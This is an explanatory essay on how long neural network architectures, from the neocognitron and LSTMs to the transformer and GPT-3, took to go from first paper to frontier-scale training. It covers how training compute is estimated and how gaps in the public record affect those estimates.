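# How long past neural network architectures took to go from first paper to frontier-scale training

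## How the time from invention to frontier-scale training is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the network by running it on examples and adjusting the weights step by step to reduce its errors. A network's architecture is the design that sets which operations it applies to the data, in what order, and with which learned weights. Nearly all of today's large language models (programs that predict text) descend from the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google published in 2017. Researchers propose new architectures every year, but most never reach the largest training runs, which now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The ones that have reached that scale took from about three years to several decades.

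An architecture's lag is the time from the first paper describing its core mechanism to its first frontier-scale training run, one close in size to the largest of its day. People disagree about whether past lags are a guide to the next one. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, so a lab willing to bet on a new design could now give it frontier-level compute almost at once. However, he expects no lab to do so while the present design still improves with scale.

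### Architecture and component

The transformer's central operation is attention, which updates each token (a word or a piece of one) with a weighted mix of information from the other tokens. A transformer layer pairs an attention step with a feed-forward step, a small network that processes each token by itself, and a large model stacks dozens of these layers. Developers can replace either step, or a smaller part such as the encoding that marks word order, and still have a recognisable transformer. A component is any part they can replace in this way.

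The line between an architecture and a component is not always clear. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful example because DeepSeek (2024) describes it in detail. One of its components is multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the store of past tokens that a model holds in memory while it writes, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI training runs. The model also replaces the ordinary feed-forward step with a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of these routed experts and uses eight for each token, plus a shared expert that handles every token, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active at a time.

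Mixture of experts could also be classed as a component, since it leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. It counts as an architecture here because it changes which weights process each token, and therefore how developers have to train and run the whole model. Other writers define the term differently. DeepSeek calls both mixture of experts and multi-head latent attention "architectures". Barnett (2025) catalogues 36 techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, and puts new layers, activation functions and position encodings in a single "architecture" category. The definition affects the measured lag. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in mid-2024 and trained V3 with it before the end of the year, so if it counts as a new architecture, an architecture can go from paper to a very large model in about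 half a year.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one addition or multiplication. It is a useful measure of a run's size because it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data, and because researchers can estimate it for systems many decades apart. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated it for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and found that it doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010 and every six months or so after that.

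Some developers publish the figure. For the rest, outsiders either multiply chip-hours by chip speed or count the operations from the design. The usual counting rule comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Almost all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication, where each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, therefore costs about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. Together:

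training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the active parameters, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* specifies, because the idle experts do no arithmetic for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times too much, and would make DeepSeek-V3 look like the largest publicly known training run at the time.

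The operation count can be checked against hardware use. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens, which Epoch AI converts to about 2.66 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips could have done roughly 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so by the operation count they ran at about 23% of their peak. Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, according to Epoch AI, but the lower figure is plausible because experts on different chips have to exchange a lot of data. If DeepSeek had published only its chip-hours, an outsider assuming typical utilisation would have estimated between 4 and 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, up to twice the counted figure. Epoch AI prefers counting operations for this reason.

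Kaplan and colleagues left out of the formula the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and a term that grows with the length of text the model attends to, which they judged small for the models they studied. The formula also fails for convolutional networks, the older design for images, because they slide one small set of weights across the whole picture and use each weight many times. For these networks, one has to count connections instead of parameters.

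Training compute also covers only the run that produced the model. For the original 2017 transformer, Epoch AI multiplies 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for a forward pass by three to include the backward pass, then by 25,000 tokens per step and 300,000 steps, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Barnett added up every model that the 2017 paper's experiments required and got 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly six times as much. By either count, the transformer started at a tiny fraction of the scale it later reached. DeepSeek-V3 took almost half a million times the compute of that single 2017 run. Later fine-tuning is also counted separately. For R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, Epoch AI put the main reinforcement-learning phase (training by trial and reward) at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of V3's training run, and warned that one assumed input could make this estimate twice too high.

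### Four dates

Comparing architectures from different decades requires the same dates for each.

- The paper date is the publication of the first paper that sets out the core mechanism.
- The parity date is the first published result in which the architecture matches the incumbent, the design that dominates the field at the time, on a test that the field takes seriously.
- The frontier date is the publication of the first model from a frontier-scale run. Developers rarely announce when training began, so publication has to stand in for it.
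- The adoption date is the point by which most of the field's leading developers build their main models with the architecture.

The lag runs from the paper date to the frontier date. The parity date splits it into the years researchers spent making the idea work and the years after, when the obstacles were more likely to be money, hardware, engineering or reluctance to take the risk. But a design can reach parity with the incumbent on a small benchmark long before anyone has good reason to spend a large training budget on it. Barnett notes that validating a technique at scale often takes far more compute than its first paper used, and that this work may be spread over several later papers.

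A run is frontier-scale if its training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest publicly known run in the same field at that date. The factor of ten is a convention. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* instead defines a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute at its release. That cut-off is also a convention, and in January 2025 it was still the top five. The same database has a fixed category, "large-scale", for models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. A fixed threshold doesn't suit a history that starts decades before any computer could have reached it. Ranking also works badly for the early period, because few systems are recorded. Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 for 1952 to 2010, so a top ten would include more than half of them.

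DeepSeek-V3 shows how the rule behaves near its edge. These are estimates by Epoch AI for three models that were already public when it came out:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Precision of estimate | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | low | 15 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | high | 12 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | low | 6 |

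DeepSeek-V3 was not a frontier-scale run when measured against Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of its day on these figures. It falls short by less than the uncertainty in Gemini's figure, but it also falls short against Llama 3.1, and it was far outside the top ten. Its training compute was, however, more than thirty times the fixed 10²³ threshold.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a run that just meets the factor-of-ten rule is as large as the record run from some seventeen months earlier. Before 2010, compute doubled every 20 months, so the same factor spans more than five years. The rule is therefore much looser for old architectures than for new ones, and frontier dates from the 1990s are less precise than those from the 2020s.

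Frontier scale is defined within a field because the largest models in some fields use far more training compute than those in others. Sevilla and colleagues found that a separate class of very large models began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in late 2015, with training compute two to three orders of magnitude above the existing trend. An image classifier from 2016 could be among the largest trained by then and still look small beside AlphaGo. Image generators similarly look small beside the largest chatbots. As of mid-2025, Epoch AI could not identify any image model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a level that GPT-4 had passed in early 2023.

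Of the four, the paper date causes the most argument. Attention dates from 2014, when Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added it to a recurrent translation network (one that reads text a word at a time). The transformer, which dropped the recurrent part and kept the attention, dates from 2017. If the endpoint is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the lag is about three years from the later paper and nearly six from the earlier one. The 2017 date is the better choice for the transformer, because its new feature was doing without recurrence, and attention had until then been a component of other designs. A single paper can also have more than one date. The reference list in Sevilla and colleagues dates the attention paper to May 2016, the month of a later revision, although the preprint first appeared in September 2014.

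Diffusion models, which generate images and other data by learning to undo the step-by-step addition of noise, are harder to date. A 2015 paper set out the mechanism, and a 2020 paper turned it into the form that later image generators built on. By the definition above, the lag is measured from 2015. Treating the 2020 version as the invention would shorten the lag by five years, so it makes sense to give both figures.

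### Gaps in the record

Closed laboratories, which sell access to their models without releasing the weights, mostly do not publish their architectures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about disclosure, including whether the developer describes the model's architecture in detail. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of that fall, but some companies did stop disclosing information they used to publish. For example, AI21 Labs gave its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. A laboratory may use an architecture for a year or more before outsiders can show it, so recorded frontier and adoption dates are more likely to be too late than too early.

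Secrecy about the size of training runs has a different effect. When the size of the largest run is secret, smaller runs look closer to the frontier than they were. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one several times larger should exist by now. Either nobody has trained one, or nobody has published enough for outsiders to estimate its size.

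Most published compute figures are estimates. Epoch AI gives its entries 90% confidence ranges, which extend in either direction by a factor of 3 for "Confident" entries, 10 for "Likely" ones and about 31 for "Speculative" ones. It cites GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry. An estimate that could be ten times too high or too low cannot settle a test with a threshold of ten, and closed models often have no better estimate.

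For many closed models, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. When checked against models with known figures, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of its larger errors was for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model, whose compute it overestimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. One case proves little, but if a new architecture gets more performance out of each operation, a method that infers compute from performance will overstate the size of the run, which is a problem for a study of new architectures.

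The record also favours successes. Epoch AI's "notable" list includes only models that set a record, were widely cited, had many users or mattered historically, and a design that stalled at small scale seldom meets any of these criteria. Barnett worked backwards from techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, so the catalogue contains no dead ends. Lags calculated from such lists describe only architectures that were scaled up. For a design published in 2021 that no one has scaled up, the correct entry in October 2026 is "five years or more", but an average over completed cases leaves that entry out. The average will therefore tend to be too short as a forecast for a newly published idea.

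## Convolutional networks and LSTMs: decades from first paper to large-scale use

Convolutional networks took 32 years to go from their first paper to a frontier-scale training run. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the recurrent design behind the best speech recognition and machine translation of the mid-2010s, took about 17. Both later dominated their fields, so the delay wasn't because the ideas were bad. Researchers disagree about how much of it was due to hardware.

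### Convolutional networks

In an ordinary, fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel of the image. This is wasteful, because a network that has learned to detect a vertical stroke in one corner has to learn it again for every other position. A convolutional layer instead slides one small grid of weights across the whole image:

y(i, j) = f( Σᵤ Σᵥ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v) + b )

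Here x is the image, w is the grid of weights, b is a constant and f is a simple nonlinear function. "Weight sharing" means that the same w and b apply at every position (i, j). The first layer of LeNet-5, a digit reader from 1998, slides six 5 × 5 grids over a 32 × 32 image. This layer has only 156 parameters but 122,304 connections. A fully connected layer with the same number of outputs would need almost 5 million weights.

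Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, first presented the idea behind convolutional networks in *Neocognitron* (1980). His network alternated layers of feature-detecting cells with layers that ignored small shifts in position. All the cells in one "plane" had the same incoming connections, each set shifted to a different part of the image. Training worked very differently from today's methods, since the network received no labels. For each pattern, the learning rule strengthened the connections of the cells that responded most strongly and copied the change across the rest of the plane.

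After twenty presentations of each digit from 0 to 4, the neocognitron could tell the five apart wherever they appeared on a 16 × 16 grid. It could distinguish all ten digits only with careful tuning. Fukushima expected a larger network to handle all ten, but his computer didn't have enough memory to test this.

The neocognitron also had no way to train all its layers together towards a stated goal. Backpropagation provides one by working backwards from the network's error to find how much each weight contributed to it. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, used it to train a convolutional network with 9,760 parameters on 7,291 images of handwritten digits. Training took three days on a workstation, and the network got 5% of the test digits wrong. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), by the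 same team, reported a 1% error rate on US postal codes when the system left about 9% of the digits unclassified.

Nine years later, *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) presented LeNet-5, which had 60,000 parameters and was trained on 60,000 labelled digits. Its error rate on the test digits was 0.95%, or 0.8% when the team added distorted copies of the training images. NCR sold it to banks as part of a cheque-reading system, which processed several million cheques a day according to the paper's abstract, or millions a month according to its introduction.

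The wider field didn't follow, partly because neural networks had a strong competitor. In the same paper, a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest possible gap between categories, also reached 0.8% error. It needed far more arithmetic (an earlier version took about 14 million multiply-adds per digit, against LeNet-5's 345,000 connections), but its training has a single best solution that an algorithm can reliably find, which wasn't guaranteed for neural networks. LeCun and colleagues called it "somewhat of a mystery" that networks with so many parameters did well on new examples.

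Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips built to draw video game graphics, sped up training by doing many simple sums at the same time. Researchers had run neural networks on them since 2004. In 2011 Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, published a GPU version of convolutional networks that trained 10 to 60 times faster than their code for an ordinary processor. Their networks set records on several small image benchmarks, including an error rate of 0.35% on the handwritten digit benchmark used for LeNet-5.

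Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). The network had 60 million parameters, and training it on about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from the team's top five predictions for 15.3% of the photographs, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features. The team got 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network with an error rate of about 18% would still have won.

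AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiply-adds for each image. Counting connections rather than parameters, as convolutional networks require, and allowing for about 90 passes through the data, its training compute was:

6 × (0.7 × 10⁹) × (1.3 × 10⁶) × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The same method gives about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP for LeNet-5, so the scale went up 200,000-fold in fourteen years.

### Long short-term memory

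A recurrent network carries a summary of what it has read, its state, from each step of a sequence to the next. In the simplest version, the new state h at step t depends on the previous state and the current input x:

hₜ = tanh(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁)

For the network to learn that a word on page one matters for a word on page two, backpropagation has to carry the error signal back through every step in between. Each step multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on U. If that factor is typically 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal is left after 100 steps, and the network learns almost nothing from the distant word. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If the factor is typically 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold, which makes training unstable. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in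 1994.

Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published their solution, the LSTM, in 1997. It adds a second channel, the memory cell c, which the network changes mainly by addition. Small learned "gates", with values between 0 and 1, control what goes in and out. In the form that became standard:

- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f·xₜ + U_f·hₜ₋₁ + b_f)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i·xₜ + U_i·hₜ₋₁ + b_i)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o·xₜ + U_o·hₜ₋₁ + b_o)
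- candidate: gₜ = tanh(W_g·xₜ + U_g·hₜ₋₁ + b_g)
- memory cell: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ
- output: hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. Along the memory cell, the error signal is multiplied at each step by the forget gate's value instead of by U. When that value is close to 1, the signal lasts for hundreds of steps. The 1997 version had no forget gate, so its cell kept adding to its contents. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins introduced the gate a few years later so that the network could clear its memory when a new sequence began.

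Hochreiter and Schmidhuber showed that their network could use information from more than 1,000 steps earlier, but only on artificial tasks with tiny networks. Speech was harder, partly because a transcript doesn't show which part of the recording contains each sound. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification, a training method that doesn't need this marked by hand. By 2013 Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Hinton had used it to train a deep LSTM that got 17.7% of speech sounds wrong on TIMIT, a standard test, which was the best result at the time. A year later Google researchers were training LSTMs on three million spoken utterances.

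In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google also applied LSTMs to translation. One LSTM converted an English sentence into a fixed-size list of numbers, and a second generated the French translation from that list. The model had four layers on each side and 384 million parameters, most of them in its word tables. The team trained it on 12 million sentence pairs for about ten days on eight GPUs. Averaging the predictions of five such models gave a score of 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a conventional system built from tables of phrases.

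Google Translate switched to LSTMs two years later. Google's Neural Machine Translation system, which Yonghui Wu and colleagues described in 2016, had an eight-layer LSTM encoder and an eight-layer LSTM decoder, joined by attention, and roughly 280 million parameters. For English to French, the team trained it on 36 million sentence pairs with 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs for about six days. Google trained its production models on 100 to 1,000 times more text. Human raters found about 60% fewer errors in the new system's translations than in those of the phrase-based system it replaced, though they judged only simple, isolated sentences.

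### What held each of them back

Compute was a hard limit for convolutional networks at first. The 1989 workstation averaged roughly 250,000 useful operations a second over its three-day run. Training AlexNet at that speed would have taken about 60,000 years. By the late 2000s, an ordinary processor could have trained it in four months to two years, based on the speed-ups that Cireșan's group measured. That is too slow for research, where a team needs dozens of attempts to get one good network, but a large company could have split the job across many machines.

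Labelled data also mattered. LeCun and colleagues gave an early version of LeNet only 2,600 parameters to suit a small set of postal digits. When they had 60,000 examples, a larger network was worth building, and error fell from 1.7% to 0.95%. The labelled image collections of the 1990s would have been too small to train a network with 60 million parameters well. ImageNet, the source of AlexNet's photographs, only appeared in 2009.

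Better training methods would also have helped much earlier. A 2022 reconstruction of the 1989 postal-code network, which had to use substitute data because the original set is lost, got these results:

| Change to the 1989 network | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| Modern training methods | 1.6% |
| About seven times more training images | 2.7% |
| Both | 1.25% |

The modern methods included a better loss function and optimiser, small random shifts of the images, and dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Together they made training take about four times as long, which in 1989 would have meant about twelve days instead of three. LeCun's group could have managed that. For this small task, the hardware of the time could have delivered much of the missing performance if researchers had known these methods.

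The role of programming tools is harder to judge. In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, which lets programmers write general code for its GPUs. Before that, they had to express their calculations as graphics operations. Even in 2011, writing a fast convolutional network for a GPU required detailed knowledge of how the chip worked.

The balance was different for LSTMs, which were probably held back more by training methods than by data. Governments and websites publish the same text in several languages, and by 2014 phrase-based translation systems had learned from such text for years. The forget gate and connectionist temporal classification both came after the first LSTM paper. In 2014, Sutskever and colleagues raised a single model's BLEU score from 26.2 to 30.6 by feeding in the English sentence backwards, which put its first words close to the first words of the French. That was a bigger gain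 than most architectural changes give, and it required no extra computation. Compute was also a limit, since the 2014 model trained for ten days on eight GPUs, and almost no one in 2004 would have had access to that much computing power.

Low expectations are the hardest cause of the delay to measure. Few researchers in the 2000s would have spent a large budget on neural networks, because support vector machines matched them on small benchmarks and had a better theory. But expectations were low partly because the available hardware and data only allowed small experiments, in which a method that improves with scale looks no better than its rivals.

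### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the deep neural network. Training one consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, which can be done in parallel, but the standard processors of the 1980s and 1990s executed instructions one after another and spent much of their time waiting for data from memory.

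Chip makers had little reason to build specialised hardware while ordinary processors kept getting faster. The specialised machines of the time, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, mostly suited the logic programming that dominated AI research, and the few chips for neural networks had no consumer market to fund them. This changed when researchers reused gaming chips (GPUs), which Hooker calls a "hardware fluke". Google's 2012 experiment in recognising cats used 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Hooker argues that software was also an obstacle, because the AI languages of the 1980s, LISP and Prolog, were awkward for neural networks, and a good set of tools for them only began to appear around 2002.

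LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, told chip designers that the history of neural networks is "inextricable from hardware", starting with a 1950s machine that stored its weights in motorised dials. Fukushima's memory problem is direct evidence of this link. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes AlexNet as the tipping point at which deep learning took off on GPUs.

But Hooker's thesis explains only part of the convolutional delay. Hooker says that most of the algorithmic parts were in place decades early, but the reconstruction of the 1989 network suggests otherwise, since ordinary training methods that nobody had yet combined cut its error by more than half. The timing also fits the thesis poorly, because researchers were running neural networks on GPUs eight years before AlexNet, and a million-image dataset appeared in between. LeCun and colleagues had already credited the progress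 of the 1990s to a combination of cheap, fast machines, large databases and better learning techniques. A defender of the thesis can reply that researchers found the later methods because GPUs made experiments cheap. This is plausible but very hard to test because, as Hooker concedes, nobody can rerun history with different hardware.

LSTMs, which her essay doesn't discuss, fit her thesis less well. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time, so a GPU can do much less of the work in parallel. Google worked around this by processing many sentences at once and putting different layers on different chips. If fit to the hardware decided everything, LSTMs should not have reached the frontier on GPUs. The thesis better explains why transformers replaced them, since transformers process every word of a training text at the same time. Edwards, in *A Bitter Lesson*, attributes the LSTM's decline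 to the difficulty of parallelising its training. Hochreiter's group has since tried to fix this with a redesigned version called xLSTM.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence chip design, for instance by writing algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which creates a market for it. This is slow, though. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and a chip only pays off if it is used for more than three years. Chip designers therefore tend to back the architecture that already has customers.

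### The two lags

| | Convolutional networks | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Paper date | 1980 (neocognitron) | 1997 |
| Parity date | 1998 on digits, 2012 on photographs | 2013 (speech sounds) |
| Frontier date | 2012 (AlexNet) | 2014 (translation) |
| Adoption date | About 2014 | About 2016 |
| Lag | 32 years | 17 years |

The convolutional figure depends on which paper counts as the first and which network counts as the first at frontier scale. If the invention is taken to be a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, the count starts in 1989 and comes to 23 years. AlexNet is the better marker of frontier scale, because image models in the 1990s all took so little compute to train that there was barely a frontier to reach. Read literally, though, the factor-of-ten rule might admit LeNet-5, which was hardly small for its day. Some of the fully connected networks in the same 1998 comparison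 needed almost three times as much arithmetic per image. AlexNet's nearest rival in size, Google's cat network, used about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for each pass over its 10 million images. It would have needed more than 80 passes in three days of training to put AlexNet outside the factor of ten.

The 2014 LSTM translation model already used about seven times as many GPU-days as AlexNet, and little else in language processing came close to it. A stricter definition of large-scale use might exclude that model and count Google's 2016 system as the first, which would make the lag for LSTMs 19 years.

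Convolutional networks led computer vision until transformers began to challenge them in 2020, but LSTMs were dominant for only a few years and were still in a strong position when the transformer appeared in June 2017. Google's 2016 English-to-French LSTM run used around 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, if its GPUs ran at about a third of their peak speed. That is about six times the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that the 2017 transformer paper gives for its larger model, and Epoch AI's lower count for the transformer would make the difference bigger. Google therefore had the chips, text and engineering for large language runs before it had the architecture that would replace the LSTM.

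## Transformers: from the 2017 attention paper to GPT-3

Google published the transformer in June 2017, when LSTMs had only just taken over machine translation. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a transformer that took about 45,000 times as much compute to train. The transformer beat the best translation systems in its first paper, so it didn't need the years of development that convolutional networks and LSTMs had needed. Researchers spent the nearly three years before GPT-3 finding a use for it that improved with scale, and then finding the money and software to train at that scale.

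### Attention before the transformer

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-size list of numbers linking the two halves of a recurrent translation system was a bottleneck. Their recurrent network kept a separate vector h for every English word, and before writing each French word it took a fresh mixture of them:

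cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · hⱼ

Here cᵢ is the mixture for the i-th French word and αᵢⱼ is the weight on the j-th English word. In this method, called attention, a small network scores how well each English word fits the decoder's current state, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

When the models were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score from 17.8 to 26.8, and the score no longer fell on long sentences. A conventional phrase-based system still scored higher overall, with 33.3 against 28.5 for the best attention model. On sentences containing only words in its 30,000-word vocabulary, the attention model scored slightly higher (36.2 against 35.6).

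Over the next three years, several groups used self-attention, which applies attention within a single text so that each word draws on the words around it. They used it for reading comprehension and summarisation, nearly always alongside a recurrent network. One exception was a small 2016 model for comparing sentences. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its developers, then proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention in translation.

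*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was built largely from existing parts. Besides attention, these included shortcut connections around each layer, from a 2015 image network, and a 2016 method of normalising each layer's outputs. The new step was to remove recurrence from a translation model altogether. Several details also mattered. For example, the model scored 0.9 BLEU points higher with eight smaller attention operations running side by side than with one large one, using the same amount of computation.

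### How self-attention works

Each token enters the layer as a vector, and three learned matrices turn it into three new ones. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key what it offers to others, and the value the information it passes on. Stacking these vectors for all tokens gives the matrices Q, K and V, and the layer computes:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens. If a token's scores for three others are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the token's output is the sum of their values, multiplied by those weights. Without the division by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, longer vectors would produce larger scores, the softmax would put almost all its weight on one token, and the error signal used for training would nearly vanish.

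The attention formula does not account for word order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector to mark its position. During training, a mask stops each position in the output from using later words, because the model has to predict them.

Transformers drop recurrence, so they can process all the words of a training text in parallel. An LSTM must process a text of n words in n sequential steps, however many chips are available. Self-attention computes all the attention scores in one matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do best. The gain applies mainly to training, where the whole text is already known, because a transformer still generates text one token at a time.

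Self-attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of scores. A self-attention layer needs roughly n² × w operations for n tokens represented by vectors of length w, whereas a recurrent layer needs n × w². With w = 512, as in the smaller 2017 model, attention takes about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-word sentence, but about ten times as many for a 5,000-word text. This hardly mattered for the early models, whose texts were short. GPT-3 processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time and used vectors of length 12,288. In the models that OpenAI compared with it, attention typically accounted for less than 10% of training compute.

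### From one machine to GPT-3

Vaswani and colleagues trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The larger model took 3.5 days to train and scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The best earlier result, from a combination of several models, was 26.4.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) puts the Transformer's training compute at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This multiplies the number of chips by the training time and a speed of 9.5 trillion operations per second per chip, which is close to the P100's peak. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) gives 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's count of 7 × 10¹⁸. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) Barnett's higher total covers all the paper's experiments, so it isn't comparable with a single later run.

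Most of the later figures come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3. They applied one counting method to several models, and each figure covers a single training run. A dash marks models they left out.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (larger model) | Google | June 2017 | 213 million | 7 × 10¹⁸ to 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
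| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | about 100 million | – |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 355 million | 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | – |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8 billion | – |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | – |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

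GPT-1 was smaller than the 2017 translation model, but its training method was new. OpenAI trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next word of ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on a small labelled dataset for each task. BERT was trained instead to fill in words hidden from a passage, and its results on language-understanding tests started what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" towards larger models.

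GPT-2 could attempt some tasks without fine-tuning, though often badly. It answered only 4% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge. Megatron-LM showed that developers could train a model too big for one chip by splitting its layers across several. Google's T5 treated every task as turning one text into another, and its largest version processed a trillion tokens in training. Turing-NLG was about twice the size of Megatron-LM but scored only 1.5 percentage points higher on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

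GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. It answered 71% of questions on the TriviaQA quiz benchmark, compared with 50% for a T5-11B that Google had fine-tuned to answer questions without looking anything up. On Natural Questions it scored 30%, below the 37% of the best fine-tuned T5. Its design was close to GPT-2's, except that alternate layers restricted attention mostly to nearby tokens. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

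From the 2017 model to GPT-3, training compute grew by a factor of

(3.14 × 10²³) / (7 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 45,000

That is about 15.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 2.3 months. Starting from the higher figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁹, the factor is about 14,000 and the doubling time 2.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues found a six-month doubling time across the field, which would give a 57-fold increase over the same period. Most of the growth in the transformer's training compute was therefore catch-up, since its first run used far less compute than large laboratories could already afford.

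### How long the lag was

The 2017 transformer run was not frontier-scale. Counting its operations directly, it used about a twentieth of the compute of Google's 2016 LSTM run, which took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A higher estimate for the transformer puts it within a factor of ten, but that comparison assumes the transformer's P100 chips ran at nearly their peak speed and the LSTM's older K80s at only about a third of theirs.

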